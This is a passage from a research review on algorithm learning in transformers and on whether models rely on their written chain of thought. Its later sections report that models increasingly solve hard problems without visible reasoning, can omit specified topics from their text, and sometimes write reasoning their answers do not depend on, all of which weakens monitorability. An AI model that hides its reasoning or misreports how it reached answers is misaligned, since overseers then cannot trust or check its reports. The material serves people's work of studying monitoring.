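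Davidovich and Ringel (2026) propose a stricter test of whether a model has learned an algorithm in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*. They note that the experiments on grokking used problems of one fixed size, so they cannot show how a method scales. In their test, a model that has learned small problems may see only a few extra examples as the problems grow, and each doubling in size must not require more examples than the last. Transformers passed on sorting items, finding a short string in a longer text and continuing a repeated sequence. They failed on finding the shortest path through a network, finding its bottleneck and analysing sentences with a formal grammar. The test measures only behaviour, so it does not show how the successful models work inside.

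### Heads that carry variables

Marcus argued in 1998 that networks of the time did not learn rules over variables, and he used patterns such as "ga na ga" to show that infants do. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the language model Llama3-70B almost the same problem. Each prompt contains two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and the start of a third. The tokens are random, so the model cannot have learned from its training text which ones go together. The model completed 95 percent of the prompts correctly.

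Suppose the prompt is "ga na ga", "li ti li", "wo fe". Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that seem to divide the work:

1. In early layers, the third token of each example attends to the earlier token that matches it. Heads there record its role, which is A in this case, and largely leave out which syllable it is.
2. In middle layers, the last token of the prompt attends to the third token of each earlier example and predicts that the next role is A.
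3. In later layers, heads look up which token has the role A in the unfinished example and return "wo".

The researchers tested the first two groups by exchanging activity between paired prompts. The same token ended each example in both prompts, but it had the role A in one and B in the other. Moving the output of the early or middle heads from one prompt to the other made the model favour "fe" over "wo", as expected if those heads carry the role. In a second experiment, both prompts followed the same rule but had the last two syllables in the opposite order. In that case the late heads mattered, and they carried the syllable itself. Yang and colleagues also found that the outputs of the early and middle heads were similar across prompts when the roles matched, even if the tokens differed.

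*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports the same signs in three first-layer heads of a model trained for the purpose.

This result is the closest among these studies to symbolic reasoning as Marcus, and Fodor and Pylyshyn, described it. The heads apply a rule to whatever token fills a role, and a separate step replaces the role with its content, as a program does when it looks up a variable's value. The result weakens the claim that networks cannot learn such rules from data. But Llama3-70B learned from a huge amount of text, so the result does not refute Marcus's point about small training sets in which one part never varies. The two rules are also very simple, and the model still gets one prompt in twenty wrong.

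The mechanisms described here come from transformers, and some of them depend on attention. The multiplication model and the heads in Llama3-70B attend directly to earlier tokens, which an SSM layer cannot do. An SSM could in principle add by rotation, because its state could carry the cosines and sines of both numbers to the last token. These findings are therefore stronger evidence against what Zubić and colleagues claim about "other deep neural networks" than against what they claim about SSMs.

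## Whether models use the intermediate results they compute or write

An intermediate value can appear in a model's vectors or in the text it writes without affecting the answer. Researchers have studied hidden values mostly with two-step questions, and written ones by cutting or altering the text before the model answers.

### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and others found that GPT-3 models could often answer both parts of a two-step question about celebrities and still get the whole question wrong. Among questions whose parts a model answers correctly, they called the share it gets wrong as a whole the compositionality gap. Suppose a model can name the directors of 60 films and give each director's birth year. If it gives the right year for only 36 when asked in one step when the film's director was born, the gap is 24 out of 60, or 40 percent.

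In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap on 18 tasks. Some chain two facts, such as a book's author and that author's birth year. Others involve giving a word's antonym in Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. (The paper calls the inner function f and the outer one g. This report uses the opposite names, so the task is f(g(x)).) Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input but no description of the task, and only exact answers counted.

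The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed on 20 to 100 percent of the compositions whose steps it could do, depending on the task. The table compares other models on four of the tasks.

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
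| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the gap did not shrink at all between the Llama model with 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned one with 405 billion. In the last two rows, only the second model writes a chain of thought before it answers. The improvement was largest for o4-mini, but Khandelwal and Pavlick do not try to explain it because OpenAI keeps the model's design secret and the model can use outside tools.

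Part of the gap may come from the prompts. A model given "Cape Fear" followed by 1942 has to infer that 1942 is the director's birth year. With an added instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it. The 39 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often a large model fails to compose two steps when the prompt specifies them.

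### Two routes to the answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked at how Llama 3 reached its correct answers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a vector from an earlier layer to score every token in the vocabulary. If the input is "bogus" and the answer is "auténtico", a high score for "authentic" in a middle layer suggests that the model found the antonym before translating it. They measured the signal by the inverse of the token's rank, which is 1 for first place and 0.1 for tenth.

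On the antonym task, the input word appeared in the smaller Llama model's layers, followed by its antonym and then the translation. On the film task, the director's name never appeared, although the model gave the right year. Most cases clearly fit one of these two patterns. In 82 percent of the examples, the signal for the intermediate value was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

The route the model took had little to do with whether it answered correctly. Across tasks, the strength of the signal for the intermediate value accounted for only 22 percent of the variation in accuracy, and the value often appeared when the final answer was wrong. To test whether the model used the value, the researchers patched activations between runs. They took the vector that carried one word's antonym from a German translation task and put it into a run that was translating another word's antonym into Spanish.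 The score of the original answer fell by 0.95, and the score of the Spanish word for the new antonym rose by 0.20. The score of the German word for it rose by 0.24, so the vector also carried something about the target language. The answer therefore depended on the antonym, but the same kind of patch had smaller effects on questions about companies.

The arrangement of the model's word vectors predicted which route it took. In some tasks, adding one fixed vector to any input gives a vector close to the answer's. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 5), and the right years have (4, 1) and (5, 4). Adding (3, −1) gives the right year for both, so the model can get the year without finding the director. Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted the best fixed vector for each task on 100 examples and tested it on the others. The better the vector worked, the weaker the signal for the intermediate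 value, with an r² of 0.65 across 12 tasks, where 1 would mean that one quantity predicts the other perfectly. Four other models gave values between 0.61 and 0.75. A second decoding method gave only 0.30.

The direct route could use the film's age, which is a good clue to when its director was born, rather than a memorized list of films and years. Llama 3 splits 1942 into the tokens 194 and 2, and the analysis covers only the first token of each item, so on this task it can show only how the model arrives at the decade. A missing signal also does not prove that the director is absent, since the model may represent him in a form that the logit lens cannot read.

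With those reservations, the same network seems to behave like an algorithm on antonyms but like a fitted association on films. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model computes a relation in a single step when its vectors represent that relation well, and composes only when they don't. They expect composition to generalize better to new cases but did not test this.

### Facts stored in the wrong layers

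Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause of failed compositions in an eight-layer transformer. They trained it on 40,000 single facts linking 2,000 made-up entities, and on 273,600 two-step questions built from only 95 percent of those facts. The remaining 5 percent, the isolated facts, appeared in none of the two-step questions.

The table shows how the model did on new two-step questions. The last column is for a version with a looped design.

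| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in other questions | Seen in other questions | perfect | 100% |
| Isolated | Seen in other questions | improved late in training | 97% |
| Seen in other questions | Isolated | near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | near chance | 84% |

The Chopin question shows why the second fact matters so much. Suppose a model has learned Nicolas Chopin's birthday only as a standalone fact. When a question names Nicolas, his name is in the input from the start, so the lower layers look up the date and the upper layers only pass it on. When the question names Frédéric instead, the lower layers first have to identify Nicolas. They finish at about the fifth layer, and the layers above it have never learned his birthday.

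Zhang and colleagues tested both halves of this explanation. They replaced the vector for the intermediate entity with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity. As training went on, the model gave the right answer after this swap more often, in step with its accuracy on new questions, so it had developed a common representation of each entity. They also found that a linear formula reproduces almost exactly what the upper layers do with single facts, but fits much less well on two-step questions, where those layers must perform a look-up.

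In the looped version, the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so whatever the model learns for the first look-up is available for the second. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, looped models got 74 to 79 percent right when the second fact was isolated and 62 to 66 percent when both facts were.

This failure differs from those in the proofs about prompts, where a later layer can search the facts listed in the prompt. Here the facts are stored in the weights, and each layer can use only the facts in its own weights. A chain of thought avoids the problem in much the same way as the loop. Once the model has written "Nicolas", the name is part of the input and the lower layers can start from it.

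### The cost of answering in one pass

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, worked out how much a transformer must store to answer such questions without writing out intermediate results. They begin with single facts, which do not each need a separate table entry. A transformer can pack a person's facts into that person's vector, with one block for the father, one for the birthplace and so on, and a small network can then pick out the block needed for the question. When the researchers trained a one-layer transformer on random facts, it learned a solution of this kind. They then froze the small network and gave the model vectors for a new set of facts. The model retrieved these without further training, so the small network had learned to select facts rather than store them.

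Longer questions are expensive. With 20 relations, such as "father of" or "employer of", there are 20³ = 8,000 different three-step questions about each person. Ravfogel and colleagues give two ways to answer them in one pass:

- The model can keep a table of all the facts in each of three layers and make one look-up per layer.
- The model can put the answers to all 8,000 questions into each person's vector, which must then be about 400 times as long as it would be for single facts.

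They also prove that a model that makes no mistakes needs either larger layers or longer vectors, although their bound is loose for vectors of medium length. If the model is allowed to write out each intermediate result, one layer is enough for any number of steps, and its vectors need to be only slightly longer than for single facts.

Both constructions resemble what experimenters have found in trained models. A model that stores answers in advance goes straight from x to f(g(x)), as Llama 3 seems to do with films. A model with a table in every layer computes g(x) first. Because it stores the second fact where the second look-up takes place, it avoids the failure that Zhang and colleagues found.

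### Dots and wrong steps

When a model writes out its steps, anyone can read the intermediate values. But the extra text could help the model for reasons unrelated to what the text means.

One test is to replace the written steps with filler, such as a row of dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could use dots in place of a written chain of thought. Its coauthor William Merrill told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought means anything. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), commercial models in 2024 gained nothing from dots, and the small transformers gained only after training on written steps that they could carry out in parallel. Newer models benefit from filler without such training. Adding 300 counting tokens to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18 to 34 percent.

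Filler tokens can help because the model runs all its layers at every token and can use the results at later tokens. Three hundred filler tokens give it 300 more positions at which to compute in parallel. They don't let it take more sequential steps, as written results would, because the dots are the same whatever the model has just computed. In the 2024 experiments, models that also trained on reasoning steps tailored to each problem still did no better with dots than without them on the longer problems.

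In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group tested more directly whether the meaning of the text matters. They trained a model on incorrect or irrelevant traces instead of correct ones, and according to Quanta, this did not make it worse at a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid steps and then gave a correct solution. Both results fit Kambhampati's hypothesis that the text only helps a model retrieve something useful. The first result shows that a model can learn to succeed without valid steps, but a model that has learned from valid steps might still rely on them.

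### Steps that make no difference

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each written step affects the model's answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and recorded how the probability of the original answer changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step was needed, and again with the earlier steps altered, to test whether the step could lead to the answer without them. A step's score is the average size of the two effects.

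Suppose the model gives its answer with probability 0.98 after the correct step and 0.96 after the altered one. With the earlier steps altered as well, the figures are 0.50 and 0.10. The score is

(0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21

A step that scores 0.005 or less is "decorative". On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B, a hybrid of attention and SSM layers. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its own work. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps barely reduced accuracy.

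Zhao and colleagues then trained a smaller model on the shortened texts. By their figures, its reasoning shrank from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third, not the 66 percent they report. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 88 percent.

A low score does not always mean that a step was useless. Checking a correct sum changes nothing, but the check would have mattered if the sum had been wrong. A model may also ignore an altered calculation because it can redo an easy one in its layers. But Zhao and colleagues show cases that these explanations do not cover. In one, they altered the earlier numbers, a later check still contained the right result, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer.

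Whether a model uses a step appears to depend on internal activity that researchers can adjust. By adding a fixed vector to the model's activity on a step it would otherwise have ignored, they could make it use that step, even when they had planted an error there.

### Steps that decide the answer

Zhao and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring steps, and accuracy dropped quickly. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located such steps in the text. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. They kept only cases where the written text had made a large difference, which excluded problems the model could solve without it.

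In gpt-oss-20b, confidence in the final answer usually jumped in a single sentence, and that jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The researchers call this sentence the commitment boundary. It came after 43 to 68 percent of the text in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the kind of problem, and often after only 13 to 23 percent in a Gemma 4 model. The models then kept writing, often as if doubting and rechecking the answer, but this later text had almost no effect on it.

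Scalena and colleagues then corrupted numbers on either side of the boundary by adding or subtracting up to 5. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b kept its original answer on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

| Numbers corrupted | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Before the boundary, wrong but related numbers did a lot of harm, whereas they should have done little if the text only helped retrieval. The model also changed its answers there for what look like good reasons. It often settled on a provisional answer with an average probability of 0.69 and later dropped it, and separate attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same provisional answers.

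The researchers counted how often the answer changed, but not how often it changed to the value that the corrupted numbers imply. A model that was computing with those numbers would reach that value, while one that was merely disrupted by the corruption might give any answer. The propagation errors in long multiplication, where models continued correctly from a wrong carry, are evidence that those models were computing with their intermediate results.

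Models also seem to use their written steps for random look-up tables and for the procedures in *Humanity's First Exam*, since they did much worse on both when they could write little or nothing.

A model can rely on its written reasoning for one question but not for another. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated how much each reasoning step shifts the final outcome. A typical response contained at least one step with a lasting effect of 0.1 or more. When the prompt included a hint, such as an expert's opinion that the answer was B, most responses contained no such step. In those cases, the model still wrote out an argument, but its answer didn't depend on it.

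### Harder problems without visible steps

Models need written steps for fewer problems than they used to. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes findings released in December 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take the student about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model took.

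*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately tested Astra on 37 sets of questions, with instructions to give its answer as the first token. The table compares Astra's accuracy with that of GPT-5.5, which also answered without written reasoning.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
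| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Hash codes | 4% | 20% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

The testers estimate that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. This estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the sets, so the testers assumed it would score zero on ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks. Without that assumption, the estimate would have been 150 minutes instead of 19.

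Perfect scores on ten look-ups are consistent with the proofs, since a model with dozens of layers has enough layers for ten successive steps. Astra's gains from filler also fit the difference between parallel and successive work. With 500 counting tokens in the prompt, its score in competition mathematics rose by 12.4 points, but its score on hash codes, which require many successive steps, rose by only 3.7.

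OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models did better without written steps when pretraining had made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also helped. OpenAI expects the improvement to continue as models grow. A design like Zhang and colleagues' loop could produce such a gain, because it lets a model reuse what its layers have learned before the model writes anything.

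Models are also gaining control over what their text contains. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase this control. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out a specified topic when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

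### What a trace is evidence of

A clear, valid chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model reached its answer that way. Astra might write a full solution to a problem it could have answered immediately, and the text would look the same whether the written steps produced the answer or only described it afterwards. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku explained an addition by saying it carried the 1, but its internal features did not perform that step.

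A missing or faulty trace is equally weak evidence that a model isn't following a procedure. The transformers that tracked rearrangements of five objects wrote no intermediate steps, but they combined the moves in a way that follows the logic of the task. When a model writes invalid steps and then gives the right answer, we know that those steps did not produce the answer, but we don't know what did.

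Experimenters can learn more about whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing it than by reading it. They could first ask for the answer without any reasoning, and then with filler of the same length in its place. If the model fails both times but succeeds with its own reasoning, the content of the reasoning helps beyond the extra computation that a longer text allows. The experimenters could then alter one intermediate value and see whether the answer changes to match.

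This test can succeed only on problems that are too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning. AISI makes a similar distinction in its advice on oversight. According to 凤凰网, it still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or that requires long written reasoning.
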